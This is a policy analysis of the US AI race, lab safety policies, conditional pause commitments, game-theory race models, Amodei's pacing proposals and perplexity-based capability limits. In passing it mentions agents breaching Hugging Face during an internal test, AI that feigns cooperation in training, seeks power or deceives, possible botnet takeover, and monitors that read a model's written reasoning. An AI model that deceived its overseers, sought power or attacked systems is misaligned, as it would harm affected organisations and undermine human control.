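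The argument also assumes the leader will use its position for safety even when doing so shrinks its lead. Anthropic doesn't say how large a decisive lead is, or what the United States should do differently once it has one. Without those details, a lab can always say it isn't far enough ahead yet to slow down, which leaves the lab open to accusations of self-interest.

The labs haven't fully decided how much of a lead they want, either. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the August letter, which says the worldwide advance of cyber capabilities "can be a net positive" because no single company should control the future. That is hard to reconcile with a decisive lead for one group of countries. The labs could say that defensive uses should spread while the most capable models stay under control, but in cybersecurity the defensive uses often require those same models.

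### What the labs ask of governments

OpenAI's June blueprint, released the day after Trump signed Order 14409, goes beyond the order's voluntary reviews. The company wants Congress to require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release, once the centre has the staff and expertise. CAISI would test each model and its safeguards and recommend changes. The lab would then have to publish the findings and its response, and could face penalties for breaking its safety and reporting duties.

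CAISI could not block a release, however. It would have a legal deadline, and if it missed that deadline for lack of staff or hardware, a lab could go ahead without penalty. This system would be much lighter than the approval department that Sacks predicts. It would also let a lab publish an alarming evaluation and still release the model, leaving customers, courts and reporters to object. A small budget would weaken the system further, since an overworked centre would miss more deadlines.

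For that reason, the plan depends heavily on a stronger CAISI. OpenAI wants Congress to make it permanent, fund it properly and let it hire quickly at competitive pay. Other agencies would lend it experts and share classified data, and it would get access to computers that can handle that data. CAISI would also certify outside organisations to inspect labs periodically. These inspections would include models that only a lab's own staff use, because a test just before release would come too late if a model had already caused harm inside the lab.

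OpenAI changed its position on incident reporting over the summer. In June it proposed that companies report serious safety incidents "involving deployed models". That wording would not clearly have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. By September, Lehane wanted labs to promptly notify in writing any organisation whose security their models breach during development or evaluation, if the models then access, alter or destroy protected systems or confidential information. He also supported federal reporting of other serious incidents, but OpenAI was still working out which ones.

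The company wants federal law to replace state laws on the same frontier risks. Until Congress acts, it supports the states, and in September it endorsed four more California bills, including some it had previously declined to back. Lehane attributed this to the recent jump in capabilities.

In the August letter, the signatories mainly ask governments to pay for cyber defence, starting with essential services that lack staff or budget. They also want governments to expand trusted access programmes faster and impose consequences on attackers. In its October blueprint, OpenAI adds security duties for companies that host or use AI models, as well as for developers.

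The labs have promised money too. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access to its cyber models, training and technical support. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos, and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Credits help defenders find flaws and draft fixes, but they don't pay the volunteers who have to review those fixes. Anthropic later identified this review as the bottleneck.

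Some critics would spend public money on basic security first. One, quoted in CPO Magazine, wants operators to take industrial controllers off the public internet, secure remote access and keep backups before governments pay to put AI "on top of insecure infrastructure". The signatories also list weak passwords and outdated systems among the problems, so the two sides disagree mostly about what to do first. A water company that can afford only one improvement this year may well gain more from disconnecting its pumps from the internet than from using a frontier model.

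Congress has yet to adopt the mandatory parts of this programme. Harrigan and Whitesides's bill relies on voluntary standards. Keith (2026) reported in *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards* that speakers from OpenAI and elsewhere, at a Washington event on 1 December, were still discussing safeguards as work for the next Congress.

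## The case that leadership talk excuses fast release

The labs' programme assumes that a country which leads in AI will use its position to make AI safer. Critics expect the reverse, because they think talk of leadership gives governments a reason to drop safeguards and companies a reason to release models early. Abiri (2025), who teaches law at Peking University, makes this charge in detail in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He accepts that AI threatens national security, but concludes that a country becomes less secure when it drops its rules to move faster.

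Abiri calls giving up oversight for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice". He says its supporters believe that each month gained does more for national security than oversight could do by reducing risk, so they want to win first and write the rules afterwards. In his view, this approach makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lead that rivals can't quickly erase, rules slow companies enough to matter, and reaching the frontier first adds more security than a hasty release takes away.

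Few people hold the doctrine in this pure form. Sacks wants companies to control what they build, and Trump's June order provides for a voluntary review. Someone can also think that one rule causes too long a delay and still accept that other rules are worth some delay. Abiri's argument works best against opposition to rules in general, such as the ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the House of Representatives passed in 2025, which never became law.

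### A lead that rivals can't erase

People who expect a lasting lead point to the cost of data centres, export controls on chips, and the difficulty customers have switching systems. Abiri answers with figures from Stanford University's AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on competing answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, an exam in many academic subjects, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and more than ten times the private investment. Abiri attributes the narrowing to falling computing costs, the open publication of models, and researchers carrying their knowledge between employers and countries.

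These figures predate the models that alarmed officials in 2026, so they can't show how large the gap is now. Exams like MMLU also hide differences between strong models, because scores bunch together near full marks.

Even a short lead might be worth having. Abiri accepts that the bargain could be rational if a year's advantage let a country secure its critical infrastructure. The labs hope to do roughly that in the defender's window. His evidence therefore counts heavily against the prospect of lasting dominance, but much less against the value of giving defenders a head start of some months.

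Fast convergence also makes regulation harder to defend. If foreign labs catch up within months and publish what they build, rules on American labs delay a dangerous capability only by months. Abiri answers that governments have to coordinate, which is far more difficult than passing a law at home.

### The cost of rules

The second assumption, which Abiri calls "low drag", is that rules slow companies down a lot. He thinks good rules often speed companies up, because companies then know in advance what a regulator will ask. Most of his examples come from other industries. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which firms test new products under supervision, and it authorised those firms 40 per cent faster than usual. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months before Congress reformed the system in 1992 to about 9.9 months in the decade to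 2022.

Both examples compare one kind of regulation with another. They suggest that a regulator works faster with enough money and clear deadlines, but not that regulated companies move faster than unregulated ones. Ten months would also use up most of the one-year lead Trump claims.

The evidence about AI itself is thinner. Abiri presents a survey of institutional investors as early data on AI regulation, but the survey was about digital assets, a category that includes cryptocurrencies. In it, 57 per cent of the investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth.

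Abiri's main example from China is the technology company Baidu, which had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months while officials carried out a mandatory security assessment. This is good evidence against Sacks, who wrote in January 2025 that China would "obviously not" restrain its companies as Biden had restrained American ones. But six months is a serious delay if leads last only months. Abiri adds that most leading Chinese models passed within weeks once officials had standardised the paperwork.

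He also concedes that bad rules can be very expensive. He says the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. He concludes that the design of a rule matters more than whether there is one. That view is reasonable, but Congress can't use it to determine whether a particular review of frontier models would be too slow.

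### Security in the near, medium and long term

For the third assumption, Abiri uses a timetable from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who described the dangers of AI to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023.

In the near term (about a year), Abiri worries most about disinformation. AI makes false pictures, voices and news reports cheap to produce. In May 2023, a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly sent stock markets down. He wants files to carry a record of where they came from, platforms to reveal how they choose what to show people, and courts to hold platforms liable for harm they could have foreseen. He argues that without legal pressure, companies face almost no penalty for spreading falsehoods and so have little reason to adopt such measures. Rules on domestic platforms would help even when the forger lives abroad and uses a foreign model.

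Abiri says much of this also applies to cybersecurity, but he hardly explains how. A label that reveals a video is fake can't stop someone from breaking into a hospital's network. He also doesn't address the claim that defenders need strong models quickly. The disputes over release in 2026 have mostly been about hacking, so this is the largest gap in his case.

For the medium term, one to three years, he stresses the danger of biological weapons. Making one used to require rare expertise, which models increasingly supply. The safeguards he discusses include screening orders for synthetic DNA, testing models before release, and controlling exports of dangerous tools. A developer under pressure to ship has little reason to look hard for faults in its own model, and nobody can recall published weights.

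This argument is strongest for safeguards that work no matter who built the model. A company that screens DNA orders can refuse a dangerous one whether the customer used an American or a Chinese chatbot, but compulsory tests of American models do nothing about an untested model from abroad.

Abiri's long-term case, which he admits is speculative, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he takes to mean AI that matches or exceeds people at planning, reasoning and making decisions. Such a system might pursue goals its makers never intended, seek power and resources whatever its task, or pretend to cooperate during training. If a government put it in charge of cyber defence or nuclear deterrence, people might not be able to switch it off after a mistake. He concludes that the safety work has to come before deployment, when a race leaves the least time for it. Part of his support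 comes from *AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario in which China steals an American model and both sides speed up. The scenario shows how these events could happen, but it isn't evidence that they will.

He then takes on three arguments for reaching AGI quickly:

- **Democracies should get there first, so that AGI reflects their values.** Abiri replies that an authoritarian government could simply acquire and modify a democratic country's model. His example is a supposed leak of Meta's Llama 3, but his source is a 2023 report about the original LLaMA. Meta published the weights of Llama 3 itself.
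- **Safety researchers need frontier models to study.** He answers that researchers already have them and still can't prevent deception, and that research can continue under controls. In 1975, at the Asilomar conference, biologists who had paused some genetic experiments agreed on containment rules and then resumed their work.
- **An early mover's advantages compound, while its safety discoveries help everyone.** He points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which stigmatised offensive programmes and let defensive research continue. But he also writes that AGI development is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons because it takes place inside commercial data centres, which makes old arms treaties a doubtful precedent.

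### Whether the race is real

Abiri accepts the race for the sake of argument, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, disputes that it exists in the form Americans describe. He calls the story of a US–Chinese race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which one of his co-authors wrote from their joint research, quotes the phrase.

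By this account, the story of a US-China race to AGI is partly fiction because China is pursuing something else. Beijing left AGI out of AI Plus and has made no concerted effort to bring computing power under central control, which a state project to build AGI would require. The leaders of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) do talk about AGI, but they have much less money than their American competitors. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) says, "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," and adds that the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

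AI companies and their investors have used the story of a race with China to seek public money and oppose regulation. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". In a review of writing on the "AI cold war", He and Heeks found critics accusing both technology firms and defence contractors of using the story for their own benefit.

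However, the argument that America must beat China doesn't always support fewer restrictions. Anthropic cites China when it asks for tighter export controls on chips, while Nvidia opposes such controls by saying that America wins when it shares its technology, so a politician who wants to beat China still has to decide whether to tighten them.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also argues that the fiction could become true, because Chinese leaders may decide they have to race if the United States prepares for one. Transformer describes a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just as the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for guardrails. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does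 not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and they advise the US government not to provoke it. They add that the United States might lose such a race, and that a race could start a war or end with nobody in control of the technology. Essays from another Cambridge project, collected in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), also warn that the race framing can become self-fulfilling, whether or not it is accurate.

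But if the prophecy has fulfilled itself and American rhetoric has pushed China into racing, the United States now has a real rival, and knowing who started the race won't remove the danger. China's latest five-year plan does include exploring routes to general AI. Abiri himself thinks Beijing makes a version of the same sacrifice. He says party leaders treat AI as a contest for national survival, and notes that in 2023 regulators dropped a licensing requirement from their draft rules on generative AI. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers.

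The rivalry is real enough for a government to plan around. The evidence that both countries are trying to reach the same goal first is much weaker, and the argument that a lead of a few months could be decisive depends on that claim.

### Safe leadership as a licence to race

The labs' version is harder to criticize because they ask for safeguards. They say careful companies must stay at the frontier so that careless ones don't set the terms. Amodei made this argument in 2023, when he warned senators of "extraordinarily grave threats" within two to three years but also said that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries. Abiri thinks this framing encourages acceleration. Under this argument, no amount of danger would count as a reason to stop, since greater danger only makes it more important for the careful company to be first.

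The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that often criticises the industry, has said that the urgency of beating China usually rests on a "nationalist assumption" that American AI would embody better values (quoted in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, 2022). In a later publication, which Abiri cites, AI Now argues that companies turned "AGI" from a technical term into a marketing slogan. If so, a company can keep changing what counts as reaching it.

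Other critics say the labs are trying to write the rules that will govern them. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed each provision of OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint. She asked what Congress would need to make the plan work, setting aside the company's motives.

Khan's most basic objection is to how OpenAI defines safety. The blueprint covers catastrophes: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and self-improving AI. It leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs, which are behind most AI regulation and impose continuing costs on a company that sells AI products. She calls this choice defensible because it covers the worst harms, but also convenient because it shifts work from the labs to the government. Treating AI as a national security matter also makes the big labs "indispensable partners rather than regulated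 parties".

Khan finds the same problem in the details. CAISI would develop its testing methods together with the companies it tests. A lab would write its own safety framework, report on how well it had followed it, and decide what to redact before publication. The annual audit would check whether the lab kept to its framework, but not whether the report was complete. Khan suggests that labs file an unredacted copy with a regulator. She also points out that there are only about five frontier labs, so government staff could assess them directly, without waiting for a new industry of private auditors.

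She worries most about timing. OpenAI wants Congress to override the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If Congress does so before CAISI has working tests, there would be a gap between the old rules and the new ones. Defining the terms could take years. The blueprint never defines "severe risk", and four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still haven't settled on a definition of a "critical" incident.

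None of this proves bad faith, and a company's self-interest doesn't make its argument wrong. Transformer acknowledges that some advocates of the race are sincere. Its own interests are also relevant, since it discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic. Motives matter more when outsiders have to take a company's word for something, such as how far ahead it is or what it left out of a report.

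Both sides can cite OpenAI's record. In a March 2025 submission, quoted by Abiri, it told the White House that state AI laws could weaken the country's competitiveness and security, and it proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the submission, which cited the rivalry to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. But fifteen months later, OpenAI asked for compulsory tests.

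OpenAI kept one request, that federal law replace state law. A critic could conclude that the company will offer Washington whatever it takes to avoid state regulation. Its endorsement of four more California bills in September counts against that reading, because those bills could bind it even if Congress never acts. Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI on federal power. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, it proposed tests modelled on aviation safety and government authority to block or reverse a release, which a company looking only for cover for fast release would be unlikely to request.

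### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Proposals to Congress require little of a lab until they become law. The lab's own safety policy is a better test of its commitment to safety, because it describes what the lab will do now.

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

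OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a different condition, which lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. According to Axios, OpenAI said in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, that it would rewrite its safety rules, so this condition may not remain in force.

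Both policies make safety depend partly on the competition, as the critics say. If two labs are three months apart and each has promised to pause only when it is at least six months ahead, neither has to pause, even if both believe their next model is dangerous. Such promises matter less in a close race, and if Abiri is right that leads are short, they will seldom apply. OpenAI's condition creates a different problem, because it gives the least careful developer some influence over everyone else's standards.

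The labs can reasonably argue that if a lab in second place stops alone, it may only let others build the most advanced models, and that once a dangerous model is public, strict limits on a similar one protect fewer people. Anthropic can also say that an honest conditional promise is better than an absolute one that it would break under pressure. But outsiders could check whether Anthropic was keeping an absolute promise. Now they also have to judge whether its lead is "significant", which the company knows more about than they do.

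The labs have also accepted delays that cost them money. Anthropic kept Mythos from general sale in April. Axios reported that OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in the summer. In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for public release in October. A purely cynical account can't easily explain these decisions.

In each case, though, the lab had already seen the danger in its own tests or, at OpenAI, in an attack on another company. A lab would find it harder to pause for a danger it only suspects, when pausing could make it fall behind the other leading labs. A promise to pause if the other labs also paused would remove much of that risk, but neither Anthropic's condition nor OpenAI's is a promise of that kind.

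## The case for slowing down together

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter calling on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work keeps up. This could give labs that are afraid to stop alone a way to slow down together. A government that built this capacity would still have to decide when to use it.

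The case for speed and the labs' programme both rest on the assumption that a company can make its models safe as it keeps building them. Supporters of pacing accept this for weaker models but think it stops being true at some level of capability, beyond which faster progress means less safety. They argue that by then the leading lab can't slow down alone without losing the lead to a less careful competitor.

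### Why capability might outrun safety

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little. The models of that time were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers would have had nothing useful to study. He compared studying them to learning about human psychology from bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes that "an extra year or two" to work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

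Two developments had changed Amodei's mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because labs were using it to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The attack is good evidence that agents can misbehave together, but the timetable is his guess.

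Recursive self-improvement is also the main reason to think that safety and speed conflict. While people do the research, a lab that doubles its capability staff can double its safety staff too. Once AI does most of the capability research, each new model speeds up work on the next, but the people who check the models may not get any faster. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects AI to help with the checking too, but probably not enough to match the possible acceleration in training, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Someone who expects AI to help equally with training and checking has much less reason to slow down.

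Amodei proposed three steps: giving outside evaluators access like an employee's inside each lab, coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The newsletter writer Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support.

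### An example with two labs

Later that month OpenAI called for international safety standards, partly to solve "collective action problems", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. In such a problem, each party acts in its own interest and all of them end up worse off.

Suppose two equally skilled labs are each finishing a powerful model. The first to finish earns 100 and the other earns nothing. Each can wait for its safety tests or hurry. If both wait, there is no disaster and each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one hurries, it finishes first nine times in ten, but there is a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves both labs with nothing. If both hurry, their chances are even again and the risk of disaster rises to 40 per cent. The table gives their average earnings, with lab A's first.

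| | Lab B waits | Lab B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A waits | 50, 50 | 8, 72 |
| Lab A hurries | 72, 8 | 30, 30 |

If B waits, A earns 50 by waiting and 72 by hurrying. If B hurries, A earns 8 by waiting and 30 by hurrying. A does better by hurrying either way, and so does B. So both hurry and earn 30 each, although each would have earned 50 if both had waited. The public, which had no say, faces a 40 per cent chance of disaster.

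A law could require both labs to wait, enforced by inspectors and a fine. Hurrying gains a lab 22 whatever the other does, so waiting becomes the better choice once the average fine for hurrying exceeds 22. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine must be more than 44. If they catch one in ten, it must be more than 220, which is over twice the prize and may be more than the lab can pay.

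The labs could also do without a fine if each promised to wait only while the other waited. If B discovers in time that A is hurrying, B hurries too, and A earns 30 instead of 72. With these numbers, A prefers to wait if B has more than about a 52 per cent chance of discovering the cheating in time. This matters for any agreement between rival countries, since no court can fine them both.

Alaga and Schuett designed such a scheme for labs in *Coordinated pausing*. When a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses some of its work, and the other developers pause related work once they hear of it. They resume when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

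### The race model

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman analysed a more general race. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its progress equals its skill minus its safety, and the team with the most progress builds the first powerful AI. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. The teams also have a level of "enmity", from 0 to 1, which measures how much they mind losing. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins as long as the result is safe, and at 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

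The three researchers looked for the equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. They found that more teams and greater enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when cutting corners matters more than skill. They were surprised to find that information also increases the danger, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can tell how much safety it must give up to get ahead.

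When every team knows every other team's skill, the leader's safety level in equilibrium is

*size of the lead ÷ enmity,*

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If it chose more safety than that, the second team would prefer to overtake it by taking even greater risks. The leader can afford full safety only if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. So even in this model, a leader can sometimes be careful alone, and people who think the United States is far ahead can use the result to argue that it needs no agreement.

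The model assumes that the first AI decides everything, that only the winner's carelessness matters, and that the teams can't make binding agreements. If latecomers can catch up, as Abiri's figures on the narrowing gap with China suggest, teams lose less by coming second and have less reason to hurry. The model therefore can't give a probability for the real race. It does give a reason to be cautious about publishing capability scores, because rivals may only learn from them how fast they need to go unless the labs also agree on a limit.

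### A speed limit in law

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for American legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out all of them. They would apply only to frontier companies:

- A lab assesses the risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and reports serious incidents.
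- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Every lab admits embedded evaluators.
- A lab waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve future ones, except for safety work. A qualified agency can extend the wait.
- Regulators stop models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

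Amodei wants federal law on frontier risks to set a minimum that states can exceed, whereas OpenAI wants it to replace state laws. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they have complied with the law.

His waiting period is meant to keep a new model from immediately speeding up work on the next one, and to give people time to study it first. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself and has delayed training its next model. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated the effects of such waits in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In his group's model, a 60-to-90-day wait starting in January 2027 delays the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version delays them by about two weeks and four weeks,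 respectively. These estimates are very uncertain, and those for the longer wait assume that it covers every small improvement to a model.

Two months is much less than the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) likened AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wants the car to stop, and had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After seeing the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85. A short wait could still be useful if evaluators found a serious fault during it and the agency then extended it.

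Amodei says clearly who should enforce the limits, but he leaves an agency such as the US testing centre to set the capability thresholds and suggests no values himself. He prefers thresholds to a cap on computing power, while Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that labs may spend on AI research. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge whether a lab's safeguards have improved enough. But labs get more out of the same number of chips each year as they find more efficient methods, so a cap would have to fall over time to have the same effect.

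### Perplexity as a threshold

Pachocki had suggested a way to measure capability eight days before Amodei's second essay. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposed that labs use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Before each token, which is a word or part of a word, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A tester takes the probability *p* that it gave to the token that really came next and repeats this over *N* tokens:

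*log-perplexity = −(sum of ln p) ÷ N.*

Perplexity is *e* raised to that power, and lower scores are better. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A newer model, at about 0.76, began to solve mathematical problems that had been open for years. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37 per cent with GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent with the newer model. Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but he doesn't know what they will be.

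Under his proposed limit, labs would agree not to go beyond a certain perplexity score until they can monitor models better, since nobody can predict which dangerous skill will come next. They might wait, for example, for a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A lab can measure perplexity before it refines or releases a model. The score also improves when a lab finds more efficient methods, which a limit on computing power would miss.

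But the score depends on how a lab divides text into tokens. Suppose two models each give the word "unpatched" a one-in-four chance of coming next. The first treats it as a single token, so its perplexity on that word is 4. The second splits it into two tokens and gives each a one-in-two chance, so its perplexity is 2. The second model looks twice as good although the predictions are equally accurate. Labs could correct for this by measuring per character, but they would still need a shared test text, and a lab that trains mostly on code would do better on code than one that trains mostly on conversation. OpenAI's sample is private, so outsiders can't repeat its test.

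The measure also misses improvements that labs make after the main stage of training. Pachocki says that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity, as Mint's *Explained* reports. The gap is serious. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart, Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, so a limit just below GPT-4's score could have let through most of OpenAI's progress in those years. Perplexity would have to be one of several measures, as Pachocki intends. He didn't propose a first limit or a date for one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

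A few hours after Amodei's November essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, built on his idea. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* looks at AI through three "lenses". Through the commercial lens, competition is good because it gives people choice and keeps power from concentrating. Through the national lens, each country has a stake in developing the most capable systems. Through the human lens, everyone shares an interest in building superintelligence responsibly. Altman and Brockman want companies and countries to keep competing while agreeing on common standards.

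Altman and Brockman propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, because people might be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding, even if it shared their values. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. To pass the first threshold, a lab would have to show that people can still monitor its models. They add that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

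They don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes. They also don't explain how the limit would apply to foreign labs. This is a large omission because companies and governments that see leadership through the commercial or national lens have reasons to break the agreement that the human lens calls for. Amodei leaves enforcement to the law, which is the better answer for American labs, but an American law doesn't bind Chinese ones.

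### Whether China would join

Amodei says American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If they slowed down alone for the year or two he hoped for, they could lose the whole lead. He would also slow China by restricting its access to advanced chips and acting against model theft and distillation. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that if American progress slowed, Chinese companies would have weaker American models to draw on. How much this helps depends on how heavily Chinese labs rely on American work, which outsiders don't know well.

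Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research at once to show Beijing that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China kept racing, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would still object if every country joined.

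Chip controls may also make a deal harder to get. Alberto quotes China's state-run Global Times describing Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and shut China out of AI governance. Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* objects to an earlier Amodei proposal on similar grounds, saying countries are unlikely to cooperate with rules that advanced economies have written without them. Supporters of the controls can reply that China has more reason to negotiate if it can't simply catch up. Both effects are plausible, and neither side has shown which is larger.

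The two governments took a small step on 25 September 2026. After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November, but its outcome is unclear. An incident channel lets one country warn the other that a model has escaped, for example, but it doesn't limit what either may build. IFP recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them.

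### Whether anyone could check

Preparation matters because a crisis may leave little time for it. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* predicts that a president will make critical decisions quickly, without a multiyear process to build expertise in verification. A government that cannot inspect its rival's data centres by then would have to choose between trusting that rival and continuing to race.

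Checking is difficult even inside friendly companies. Mowshowitz says that evaluators at the labs have not received the full access that employees have, partly because the labs want to protect trade secrets. He also expects that a company could write a risk report that satisfies the law but reveals little. In the two-lab example, inspectors don't have to catch every violation, but a rule without fines fails if they miss about half. Amodei's plan can use legal penalties to make up for weak inspection up to a point, while OpenAI's relies much more on each lab being able to see what the others are doing.

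### Who gains from a limit

Within hours of Amodei's November essay, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, objected, like Vance and Sacks, that regulation protects the biggest companies. He added that Amodei said nothing about controlling the officials who could switch AI off. Critics gained some support in October, when a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked. One of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise the bill's treatment of state laws, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

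The economist Alex Tabarrok, cited in the same article, replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of sight, whereas people are debating AI rules in public. A capability limit also holds back the leading lab, because its rivals can keep improving until they reach the same limit. Compliance costs favour incumbents more clearly, since a rich company can pay for audits that a newcomer can't. Congress could reduce that advantage by paying for the audits.

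President Trump is a more immediate obstacle, since he rejects a slowdown and could veto a law like the one Amodei wants. A voluntary agreement would not need his signature, but every leading lab would have to join, including Google. By Freedom Bunker's count, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, the last less than two weeks before Anthropic announced its delay. Amodei also warns that some coordination between companies is legally difficult and will require government support, and Trump's Justice Department would help decide whether to bring an antitrust case.

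## How defenders get early access to frontier models

Companies and governments already have arrangements for who may use a new model first, even as they argue about limits on future ones. The US government set up its own in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, and OpenAI and Anthropic run separate programmes. The order mainly gives officials early access to a model. Whether a bank or a water utility gets it soon afterwards depends much more on the labs.

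### What Order 14409 provides

Section 3 of the order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to prepare two things. The first was a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measure how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides whether a model's abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency for cyber defence, but doesn't need their agreement.

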